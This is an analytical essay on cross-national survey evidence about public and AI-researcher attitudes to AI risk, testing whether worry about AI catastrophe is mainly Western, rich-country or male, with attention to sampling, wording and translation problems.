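Worry varies far more among countries within each income group than between the two groups, so a country's wealth seems to matter little. Young Europeans were the least worried of the four regions, and young Africans and Latin Americans were the most worried, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' idea that worry about AI is Western. The strongest evidence for that idea comes from the United States, where young people were as worried as those anywhere else.

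The answers also show that people can be hopeful about AI and still think it dangerous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes South-East Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI, but GlobeScan ranked Indonesia among the most worried countries.

Answers differ more by language than by country income. English is an official or main language in ten of the 33 places: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong, India, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. On average, 32 per cent of young people in these ten places called AI's dangers very serious, compared with 23 per cent in the rest. The difference is about 10 points among both high-income and middle-income countries. Fears about AI may spread through English-language news, films and social media.

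If so, critics such as O'Sullivan could reply that people in India and Kenya have picked up a worry that a well-funded Western movement promotes. But nobody predicted this pattern, and there are so many ways to divide up 33 countries that one of them is likely to produce a gap by chance. Indonesia and Hong Kong also don't fit the pattern. People may have been thinking of something other than catastrophe, and GlobeScan discusses the results mainly in terms of jobs and economic opportunity.

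The country figures are also imprecise. The full survey averaged about 970 people per country. If a fifth of them were Gen Z, each country's Gen Z result is based on about 190 people and has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points. Chance could explain the gap between India and Kenya (34 per cent), but the gap between India and China is much too wide for that. None of the 33 countries is low-income, so these results don't cover the world's poorest people.

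### AI compared with other threats

In The Elders' poll, 60 per cent of respondents called AI a significant threat, compared with 76 per cent for climate change and 71 per cent for pandemics. Sixty-five per cent wanted more international governance of AI, and 29 per cent said they knew little or nothing about its risks.

The summary gives a separate American figure for climate change (62 per cent) but no country figures for AI. Still, the total implies that at least about half of the respondents across South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia called AI a significant threat. Americans made up about a fifth of the sample, so the share in the other four countries would be about half even if every American had agreed. It is probably higher, since it is very unlikely that they all did.

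Much of this worry is probably about familiar dangers. Eighty per cent feared cyberattacks that use AI, and 81 per cent were worried about losing jobs to automation. At least a fifth of respondents must have feared AI-driven cyberattacks without calling AI a significant threat, which suggests that they reserved "significant" for very serious threats or answered the two questions without much care. These results do not show how many people think AI could kill everyone.

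The Elders also had a stake in the results. They used the polling in their *Intergenerational Call to Action* (2024), part of a campaign before a United Nations summit. A month later, in an October statement, The Elders (2024) said that without proper global governance, the rapid progress of AI posed "an existential threat to humanity". Their stake makes the missing wording more of a problem, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

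AXA's survey measures priority more directly because it asked people to choose five risks from a list of 25 and rank them by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. The public ranked "risks related to AI and big data" 11th, up from 19th a year earlier. Europeans ranked it markedly lower than people in other regions, the opposite of what the priority claim predicts. Some people may have picked the category because they worry about big data and privacy, and the survey dates from the first year of ChatGPT's popularity.

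AXA also questioned almost 3,500 risk experts, a well-paid group drawn from its own staff and professional networks. They ranked AI fourth among risks, much higher than the public did. Support for a pause in AI research was highest among experts in Asia, where 80 per cent thought it necessary, compared with 51 per cent in Europe. The figure was 43 per cent among German experts and 40 per cent among French ones.

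### Superintelligence and loss of control

Hampson and colleagues asked about trust in advanced AI separately from trust in AI in general. Fifty-two per cent of respondents trusted AI overall, and 51 per cent trusted "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks. Fewer trusted AGI (46 per cent) or superintelligence (40 per cent), which they defined as AI that surpasses humans on almost all tasks. Only 10 per cent trusted superintelligence very much.

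They published no regional figures for superintelligence, but some people in Africa, Asia or Latin America, or in Australia, must also trust it less than AI in general. Their overall figure for trust in AI matches an average that gives each of the 16 countries equal weight. Six of those countries are in Europe or North America, where about 38 per cent of people trusted AI. If those six accounted for the whole 12-point difference between trust in AI and trust in superintelligence, their trust would have to drop by 32 points, to about 6 per cent, which is implausible when the average for all 16 countries is 40 per cent.

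But someone might distrust superintelligence without fearing it, for example because they think companies exaggerate what it could do. An article about the survey by Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Ipsos Global Survey*, suggests that the term evokes "dystopian visions of machines beyond human control", but the published results don't include respondents' reasons.

On another item, 31 per cent thought AI would reduce the control people have over their own lives, the same share thought it would increase it, and the rest expected no effect. The answers could reflect worries about employers or governments as easily as worries about an AI system that nobody can stop.

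People who trust AI may still want limits on it. In Kenya and South Africa, the two African countries in the survey, 76 per cent of respondents trusted AI overall, compared with 31 per cent in North America. But 86 per cent of the African respondents wanted their government to do more to regulate AI, as did 80 per cent of the North Americans.

Public First's poll came closer to measuring fear of losing control of AI. According to Zhang and Johnson, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. The countries polled included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, as well as eight richer ones.

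Their article doesn't break down that fear by country, and the overall results can't show how countries differ. For example, just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns. That could mean about a third in every country, or half of people in the eight richer countries and 15 per cent in the seven poorer ones. The critics' priority claim would be wrong in the first case and fairly well supported in the second. The article does compare countries on whether people think AI will make society better or worse, with Americans and Canadians the most negative and Nigerians the most positive, but general optimism doesn't reliably indicate how much people fear catastrophe.

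### What Chinese respondents say about extinction

Among non-Western countries, China matters most to this question because it alone has companies that compete closely with the leading American AI developers. GlobeScan's figure of 13 per cent suggests that young people in China see relatively little danger in AI. More detailed evidence comes from students and people who already follow the technology, rather than from a cross-section of the public.

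Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students in April 2024 at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities. They asked how worried the students were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the human race. Seventeen per cent agreed that AI could pose such a threat, 64 per cent disagreed, and 19 per cent were neutral or unsure. Because the question was about worry but the answers were about agreement, some students who disagreed may have meant that AI couldn't threaten humanity at all, and others only that they weren't worried about it.

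The students also ranked AI last among five possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities had found almost the same thing among American adults, so a low rank for AI isn't unique to the Chinese students.

Extinction ranked higher when students compared dangers from AI directly. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes, at 27 per cent, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality. When Corvino and Li also counted lower choices, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation. Existential risk came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' American test of campaign messages.

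Corvino and Li used the exact wording of another Rethink Priorities question, which asks how much people worry in daily life about the effects AI could have on their lives. About 31 per cent of the students were worried, 49 per cent were somewhat or not at all worried, and 20 per cent were neutral or unsure. In the American survey, 72 per cent worried only a little or not at all. The middle option prevents an exact comparison, but on this question, which has the closest match in wording, the Chinese students don't look less worried than Americans.

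Eighty per cent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. Men were more optimistic than women (83 per cent to 76 per cent), as they are in American polls.

### Chinese support for a pause

Thirty-five per cent of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI, and 43 per cent opposed it. Corvino and Li compare this with American polls from 2023, in which 51 to 61 per cent supported a similar pause and 19 to 25 per cent opposed it.

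An earlier Chinese survey found opinion evenly split on pausing AI development. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Within about a week, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing and a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had surveyed 566 people across China for the centre's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). Thirty-three per cent wanted a pause (27 per cent supported the one in the letter and 6 per cent wanted one on all large models), 31 per cent opposed a pause, and 30 per cent thought it wouldn't work.

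That last option makes the result harder to interpret, because someone can share the fears behind the letter and still think a pause would fail. Some supporters of a pause wrote that they feared loss of control, the enslavement of humanity or the destruction of the world. But 86 per cent of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society. The sample included AI researchers, and 92 per cent of respondents already knew about large AI models, so they were much better informed than the general public.

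Ninety-one per cent of respondents wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. Even among those who opposed the pause, 83 per cent did.

The Elders' summary reports a far higher figure, with 79 per cent of Chinese respondents saying AI development should pause. This figure can't come from The Elders' own poll, which didn't include China. The summary lists it among findings from existing research but cites no source.

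The Chinese figure of 79 per cent could plausibly have come from AXA's 2023 survey, which included a question about a pause in research. Carrier Management (2023) reported that support was strongest in Asia and the United States. Kwon's (2023) AXA report in *Risk* compared attitudes to risk in China and four other countries in 2022, which suggests that the company's surveys include Chinese respondents. The 79 per cent figure also fits fairly well with AXA's overall figure of 70 per cent.

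This is only circumstantial evidence, and even a confirmed link wouldn't make the 79 per cent comparable with the 33 and 35 per cent in the other surveys. AXA asked about AI and "other disruptive technologies", which is vaguer than a six-month halt to specific AI systems. People can also want a pause because they worry about jobs or surveillance. Without a source or the question's wording, the figure is weak evidence that most Chinese people want to stop AI, and even weaker evidence that they fear extinction.

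### How far to trust the Chinese answers

Chinese respondents may give answers they think the authorities would like. Corvino and Li paid students through the messaging app WeChat, so each student had to give an account ID. The two researchers warn that fear of repercussions could affect answers, especially on political questions. Eighty-five per cent of the students supported government regulation of AI, and 61 per cent disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both majorities matched the government's position. But one of the researchers said, in a discussion of the *Survey* post on the online forum LessWrong, that nobody had given them any trouble and that students seemed relaxed about taking part.

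Fear of the authorities is a less convincing explanation for the low level of worry about extinction, because Chinese officials also warn about AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, collects several of these warnings. One official called for rules to keep AI from becoming a "Pandora's Box", and in 2024 Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A student who said AI could threaten humanity would therefore not be openly contradicting the government. But the government also promotes AI as a source of economic growth, so some students may have felt that optimism was the more acceptable answer.

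The choice of respondents is probably a bigger problem. The South China Morning Post (2026) describes a University College London survey in which 96 per cent of Chinese respondents used AI at work every week. That can't be true of the whole population, which includes farmers, pensioners and people without jobs. Surveys that mainly reach urban workers, students or people interested in technology may miss those who know least about AI or have most to lose from it.

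Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that optimism and fear about AI can look the same from the outside among people who lived through China's mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who rushes to learn to use AI for fear of losing their job could easily look like an enthusiast in a poll.

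## Attitudes to AI in rich and poor countries, and how comparable they are

The critics' best geographical evidence comes from polls that ask people to weigh their worries about AI in general against their hopes. The most negative answers often come from rich Western countries. But when GlobeScan asked young people how serious AI's dangers were, it found little difference between high-income and middle-income countries.

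### More concerned than excited

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and about 5,000 Americans, conducted in the first half of 2025. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50 per cent in both the United States and Italy, 49 per cent in Australia, 45 per cent in Canada and 19 per cent in India.

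Counting every country equally, the average share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 36 per cent in the 16 high-income countries and 32 per cent in the nine middle-income ones, but individual countries varied widely. Brazil, a middle-income country, had the fourth-highest share, at 48 per cent, while South Korea, a high-income country, had the lowest, at 16 per cent. Two other high-income countries, Israel (21 per cent) and Japan (28 per cent), were also below Kenya (31 per cent).

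A critic could reply that the charge is about Western countries rather than rich ones, and that South Korea, Israel and Japan are not Western. The gap is wider when countries are grouped that way, with an average of 40 per cent across Europe, North America and Australia and 29 per cent everywhere else.

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports a newer survey, which ended in June 2026, just before the summer's security incidents. In the median high-income country, 40 per cent of people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31 per cent in the median middle-income country. The gap was larger on economic questions. The median share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs was 55 per cent in high-income countries and 36 per cent in middle-income ones. For those who expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor,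 the medians were 35 and 22 per cent. These expectations were also much more closely correlated with a country's GDP per person than general concern was. Rich countries therefore differ most clearly in their worries about jobs and inequality, which are not the worries critics attribute to rich Western men.

These rankings can also change quickly. According to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), the share of Swedes under 35 who were mainly concerned rose from 24 to 45 per cent in one year.

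### Nervousness and excitement

The Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly online survey, asks people separately whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and whether they make them excited. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition, gives results for 23,532 adults in 32 countries, interviewed in March and April 2026.

The table shows 12 of the 22 countries that appear in both surveys. The 2025 percentages come from Poushter and colleagues and the 2026 percentages from Ipsos. "Some excitement" covers people who were mainly excited or equally excited and concerned.

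| Country | Mainly concerned, 2025 | Some excitement, 2025 | Nervous, 2026 | Excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 48 | 64 | 33 |
| Italy | 50 | 49 | 45 | 47 |
| Australia | 49 | 51 | 67 | 36 |
| Brazil | 48 | 47 | 41 | 52 |
| Britain | 39 | 59 | 62 | 29 |
| Argentina | 39 | 54 | 44 | 43 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 63 | 43 | 76 |
| South Africa | 30 | 60 | 53 | 68 |
| Germany | 29 | 70 | 41 | 37 |
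| Japan | 28 | 71 | 31 | 47 |
| India | 19 | 55 | 63 | 79 |
| South Korea | 16 | 83 | 40 | 74 |

India had the second-lowest share of mainly concerned people in the Pew survey but is among the five most nervous countries in the Ipsos survey. Brazil ranks higher for concern in Pew than for nervousness in Ipsos. Part of the reason for these differences is that Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so someone who is very worried about AI but equally excited doesn't count as mainly concerned. A country with a low share of mainly concerned people can therefore still have many worried people.

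Across all 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, nervousness about AI hardly differs by income, averaging 51 per cent in high-income countries and 49 per cent in middle-income ones. Excitement is much higher in middle-income countries, at 67 per cent compared with 42 per cent in high-income ones. Within the United States, richer and poorer people were also about equally likely to be scared of AI, but there the richer people were more hopeful.

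People in Western countries are somewhat more nervous than people elsewhere, but only because of the English-speaking countries. The average share who are nervous is 65 per cent in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, and 47 per cent in both the nine countries of continental Europe and the 17 countries outside the West. India, Singapore and South Africa, where English is an official language, are all above the non-Western average. GlobeScan's results for young people had a similar pattern, so this one is less likely to be due to chance. The Pew survey fits the pattern less well, because continental Europeans were more often mainly concerned than people outside the West (37 against 29 per cent).

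Ipsos also found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous and most positive about AI, which is the opposite of what the concern claim predicts within countries.

Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose most sharply in India between the 2024 and 2025 Ipsos surveys, by 14 points, while excitement there rose by only 2. But the 2026 edition lists India's earlier results as unavailable. Ipsos may no longer consider them comparable, in which case some of the rise could reflect a change in how it surveys India.

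### Will AI mostly help or mostly harm?

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) covers much poorer places than Pew or Ipsos do. Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for the poll, and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Thirty-nine per cent said it would mostly help, 28 per cent said it would mostly harm, and 30 per cent had no opinion or didn't know. Forty-two per cent of men said it would mostly help, compared with 35 per cent of women.

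People in poor countries were among the most pessimistic about AI. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, 35 per cent of people in low-income countries and 34 per cent in lower-middle-income countries expected AI to do mostly harm. The share was 51 per cent in Eastern Africa but only 13 per cent in Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea. In the United States it was 34 per cent, about the same as in poor countries.

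The poll is the strongest evidence that worry about AI is not confined to rich countries, but it provides little evidence about worry over catastrophe. The foundation suggests that people in some countries think AI would reinforce existing discrimination. If so, the result supports many of the critics' views on whose concerns deserve attention.

The 2021 poll also predates ChatGPT, and the regional pattern was different two years earlier. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* reports that in 2019, expectations of harm were highest in Latin America and the Caribbean (49 per cent), North America (47 per cent) and Europe (43 per cent). In 2021, people in most of Europe were more likely to expect help than harm. East Asia was the most optimistic region both times, so its optimism looks more stable than any gap between rich and poor countries.

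### Online samples in poorer countries

Online surveys leave out many people in poor countries. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, only 22 per cent of people in low-income countries said they had been online in the previous month, though access has probably improved since.

For a 2026 youth survey, the charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere and Cambridge universities collected answers from 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, with Britain for comparison. They describe the results in an article on the South African website Stuff. Nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve education and learning, and half expected it to improve their job prospects. In most of the ten countries, young women were more concerned than young men. People who used AI more often tended to worry more, particularly about who owns their data and how powerful AI companies have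 become.

Two-thirds of these respondents used AI every day. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that only 15.4 per cent of working-age people in developing countries used a generative AI tool at all in the first quarter of the year. Young people use AI more than older people, but not by enough to make this group typical. The survey also had about 170 respondents per country, so it is better evidence of the views of keen young AI users than of young Kenyans or Nepalis in general.

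Ipsos warns that its samples have a milder version of the same problem. It considers them representative of adults under 75 in 17 countries, including Argentina and most of the rich ones. In the other 15, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, its respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

Comparing the Pew and Ipsos surveys gives a rough idea of how much the makeup of the sample matters. Of the 22 countries they share, 15 have a representative Ipsos sample. In all 15, the share who told Ipsos they were excited was lower than the share who had expressed some excitement to Pew. In the seven countries with a more urban and affluent Ipsos sample, it was higher in all but Israel, by as much as 24 points in India. The surveys differ in wording and year, but these differences apply to every country, so they can't easily explain why the gap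 runs in opposite directions in the two groups. National habits of answering might, since most of the seven are middle-income countries. Argentina is a useful check because it is a middle-income country with a representative sample. Its Ipsos figure was 11 points lower than its Pew figure, a gap similar to those in the rich countries.

Online samples therefore probably make poorer countries look more enthusiastic about AI than they are. In about half of the countries in the Pew survey, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and online surveys tend to miss these people. Roupakia reports in *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* that only 36 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women in that region told the World Risk Poll that AI would mostly help. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 77 per cent of Indonesians and 74 per cent of Thais said that AI products had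 more benefits than drawbacks. The two polls were five years apart and asked different questions, but differences in who was surveyed could also explain some of the gap.

Sampling is unlikely to explain all of the difference between rich and poor countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. That survey was also online, and Stanford HAI notes that its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. But the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

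### Opinions about something unfamiliar

Pew avoided the online problem by interviewing people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, but this meant questioning people who knew little about AI. Only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 53 per cent of Japanese. Including those who had heard or read a little raises the shares to only 46 per cent in India and 48 per cent in Kenya. The 2026 survey added countries with still lower awareness, such as Bangladesh, where 4 per cent had heard or read a lot, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026).

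Many people gave an opinion about AI without saying that they had heard even a little about it. In Kenya, 91 per cent of respondents chose one of the three answers about concern and excitement, so at least 43 per cent of all respondents must have been in this group. In India, the equivalent figure is at least 28 per cent. These people may have been reacting to the interviewer's wording or to new technology in general.

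Some people gave no answer, which lowers the share choosing each answer in their country. About 26 per cent of Indians and 20 per cent of Nigerians and Turks gave none, compared with 2 per cent of Americans. Leaving these people out raises the average share who are mainly concerned from 32 to 35 per cent in middle-income countries, but only from 36 to 37 per cent in high-income ones. This removes more than half of the small gap by income. The gap between Western and other countries shrinks by a smaller proportion, from 11 points to 8.

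Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found the same pattern within many middle-income countries. Richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect AI to cut jobs, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. Much of the difference therefore reflects who has an opinion, although it resembles the critics' picture of a worried elite.

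Pew surveyed almost all the rich countries by telephone or online. If people give more positive answers to an interviewer in their own home, the survey method could also explain some of the difference between rich and poor countries.

### Agreeing with everything

Survey researchers have long worried that people in some countries are more likely to agree with any statement, or to choose the strongest answer. The Ipsos results for India suggest that this is a real problem. Sixty-seven per cent of Indian respondents agreed that they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway, and 63 per cent agreed that they trusted AI tools and so didn't check their work. At least 30 per cent must have agreed with both statements, which come close to contradicting each other. China's figures imply a similar overlap. In the United States, 49 per cent agreed with the first statement and 23 per cent with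 the second, so it is possible that nobody agreed with both.

If a habit of agreeing raises nervousness and excitement by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes its effect. Nervousness then exceeds excitement by 17 points in the average Western country, while excitement exceeds nervousness by 16 points elsewhere, so the optimism outside the West remains after the correction. But the habit could also have inflated nervousness outside the West. In that case, the real level there is below 47 per cent and the West is more nervous by comparison than the raw figures suggest, which would support the critics.

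Strong opinions are harder to distinguish from a tendency to choose strong answers. When Pew asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI, 71 per cent of Indians said they trusted it "a lot". They may trust it that much, or they may choose the ends of a scale more readily than Germans do.

### What Gallup learned from testing its questions

Translation can change survey results. "Nervous" may be a milder word in English than its nearest equivalent in Japanese or Polish, which would make it easier for English speakers to admit to. This could explain some of the high nervousness in English-speaking countries. It explains GlobeScan's similar pattern less convincingly, because GlobeScan's question didn't use the word.

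People also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes how the firm prepared questions for more than 140 countries. In late 2025, local interviewers asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain how they understood each draft question and arrived at an answer.

Most participants took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". When Gallup tried defining AI as technology that does things usually requiring human thinking, the definition confused people more than it helped. The final version lists common uses and names tools familiar in each country. That makes the question easier to understand, but it also directs attention to products that write text or make pictures. The World Risk Poll's 2019 question was about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions",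 which someone could reasonably fear without being worried about chatbots.

Gallup also tested a question asking whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. Participants had plenty to say but resisted choosing one. One Indian participant said they were 70 per cent hopeful and 30 per cent worried. Others were hopeful for themselves but worried for people starting their careers. Gallup replaced the question with a yes-or-no question about each feeling.

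That decision greatly affects the headline result. In the 2025 Pew survey, which asked people to weigh concern against excitement, the mainly concerned outnumbered the mainly excited in 23 of 25 countries. Yet *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled. The countries and dates differ, but the change of format could account for much of the reversal. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) still describes high worry in Western countries, so that part of the pattern appears with both formats.

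Forty-eight interviews can't establish that a question means the same thing in 140 countries, though they can reveal a bad one. Gallup also planned to skip the questions about feelings for people who have never heard of AI. This avoids collecting meaningless answers, but in a country where half the population is unaware of AI, the results will describe only the other half.

### Why people outside the West may be more hopeful

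Even after these corrections, people in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America seem more hopeful about AI than people in the West. One likely reason is that they expect it to make their countries richer. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 77 per cent of Chinese and 65 per cent of Indian respondents thought AI would improve their country's economy within three to five years, compared with 24 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Canadians. Ipsos found that people also tended to be more excited about AI in countries where more of them expected it to help the economy. Ipsos suggests that a disruptive technology appeals more to people who want to change their position in the world than to people who are comfortable and want to protect what they have.

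This is plausible, but liking AI could also make people expect economic benefits from it. People in these countries also expect some economic harm. Among workers, 58 per cent in India and 64 per cent in Thailand thought AI was likely to replace their own job within five years, compared with 25 per cent in the United States.

Trust in government may also help to explain why concern varies between countries. Across the 25 countries in the 2025 survey, the share who trusted their own country to regulate AI had a correlation of about −0.5 with the share who were mainly concerned. (A correlation of −1 would mean that concern fell in a straight line as trust rose, and 0 would mean no linear relation.) Greece had the least trust, at 22 per cent, and India had the most, at 89 per cent. Without those two countries, the correlation weakens to about −0.35. Trust helps to explain the level of concern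 in Brazil, where only 36 per cent trusted the government to regulate AI. It does not help to explain the level in South Korea, where trust was average, or in Australia and Canada, where trust and concern were both fairly high.

People in poorer countries may also have seen less bad news about AI. Awareness and concern rise together across the 25 countries, but only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.36. Japan had the highest awareness and fairly low concern, while Brazil had low awareness and high concern. Within many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited. The World Risk Poll also counts against this explanation, because some of the regions with the least internet access were the most pessimistic.

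Expected economic gain has the best support of the three explanations, mainly because the differences between countries are so large. None of these surveys can show that expected gain causes the optimism.

### Hope alongside fear of catastrophe

People can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still fear that it will cause a catastrophe. A person could think AI has a 90 per cent chance of making their country richer and a 5 per cent chance of eventually killing everyone. They could truthfully say that AI will mostly help, that it excites them and that it might end the human race.

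Many people report both hope and worry. In the survey described by Melbourne Business School, 68 per cent were optimistic about AI and 61 per cent were worried, so at least 29 per cent were both. In the Ipsos survey, people under 35 were the most nervous age group and also the most excited. One South African in Gallup's interviews was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but also feared that "this thing is gonna kill us".

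Believing that AI will be powerful may encourage both hope for great benefits and fear of losing control of it. Eighty-eight per cent of Chinese and 84 per cent of Indian respondents told Ipsos that AI products would profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years, compared with 53 per cent of Americans. By contrast, an American who thinks AI is an overrated way to cut jobs would answer almost every question here negatively without fearing extinction.

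## What AI researchers say, by gender and region

AI researchers vary less in education and knowledge of AI than the public does. If being a man or a Westerner makes people more likely to fear an AI catastrophe, that effect should be easier to see among researchers.

Two teams have surveyed thousands of researchers since 2023, and their best-known results seem to conflict. In one survey, 3 per cent of researchers said existential risk worried them most. In the other, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

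### The worry researchers name first

The 3 per cent comes from a survey that University College London (UCL) ran in English in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. Men made up 81 per cent of the sample and women 18 per cent. Only 17 per cent of respondents were in low- and middle-income countries, a category that normally includes China, India and Brazil.

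The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she acknowledges that this involved subjective judgment. Existential risk came 16th, at 3.4 per cent. Malicious use came first (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1).

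Some worries about catastrophe fall outside the "existential risk" category. The team counted three related topics separately: "alignment and control", or keeping AI in line with human values (4.0 per cent); "advanced AI", which covers superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent); and "disempowerment", the loss of human agency or meaning to automation (1.0 per cent). The percentages in the full table add up to about 137, so some answers fell under several topics. The share of researchers who gave an answer in at least one of these four categories is therefore between 4 and about 10 per cent. A few of those who named malicious use may also have had mass death in mind, for example from a virus that someone designed with AI.

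Karanam concludes, correctly, that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios, but few other worries were common answers to this question either. Researchers named bias (4.5 per cent), privacy (4.0) and inequality (3.8) only slightly more often than existential risk, and these are among the harms that critics say talk of extinction draws attention away from.

According to Karanam, the share who named existential risk was about the same in universities and companies. Her table doesn't split the answers by gender or country, but the totals limit how common this answer could have been among men in rich countries, who made up at least 64 per cent of the sample. If the people who answered this question were typical of the sample, at most about 5 per cent of these men named existential risk, and that assumes nobody else did. So whatever the gender gap is, existential risk isn't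 the main worry of most men in the field.

### Why few researchers put it first

Asking researchers to name a single worry understates how many share each concern. Tech Brew (2025) reports that when the UCL team asked about particular dangers, 77 per cent of researchers were concerned about misinformation, although fewer than 9 per cent named it in the open question. Sixty-five per cent were concerned about the use of personal data without consent, and 59 per cent about cybercrime. Fifty-four per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 per cent thought the reverse. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that researchers were more positive than the public about AI's benefits but shared the public's concerns about disinformation, data use and cybercrime.

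The open question shows what researchers are already thinking about, as pollsters' priority questions do for the public, whereas a probability estimate shows what researchers consider possible when asked.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

The longest series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the project's survey rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round was the largest. For that round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people did, or 15 per cent of those with working email addresses.

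Each participant answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the answers as percentages.

| What might cause this outcome | Number of people | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10 | 19.4 |
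| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. Depending on how the question was worded, between 41 and 51 per cent of participants put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second row shouldn't be higher than the first. Different people answered each question, but chance alone would rarely produce a three-point gap between the means of groups this large. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome seem more likely, as it seems to have when YouGov asked Americans about extinction.

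Grace and colleagues mention a more serious problem. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that somebody who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that researchers have found the effect only once. I find the first reply fairly convincing, particularly for the many researchers who gave 10 per cent or more, but it doesn't show that the estimates are precise.

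AI Impacts also deliberately included permanent disempowerment in its questions alongside extinction, and acknowledges that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability people gave. The answers are therefore a reasonable measure of belief in catastrophic AI risk, but a poor measure of how many researchers expect everyone to die.

The two surveys agree fairly well on what deserves concern. Grace and colleagues asked about 11 troubling scenarios, and the spread of false information concerned the most researchers, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When given a description of the alignment problem, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but participants generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Many researchers take the danger seriously without giving it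 priority, like the American voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

### Researchers educated in Asia

The 2023 survey provides the best regional comparison. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent among those who studied in North America or Europe. If the concern claim were correct, we would expect the Asian-educated group to give the lower estimate.

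The difference may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Nearly half of all participants gave 10 per cent or more, so a group's median can double from 5 to 10 per cent if only a few more members choose 10.

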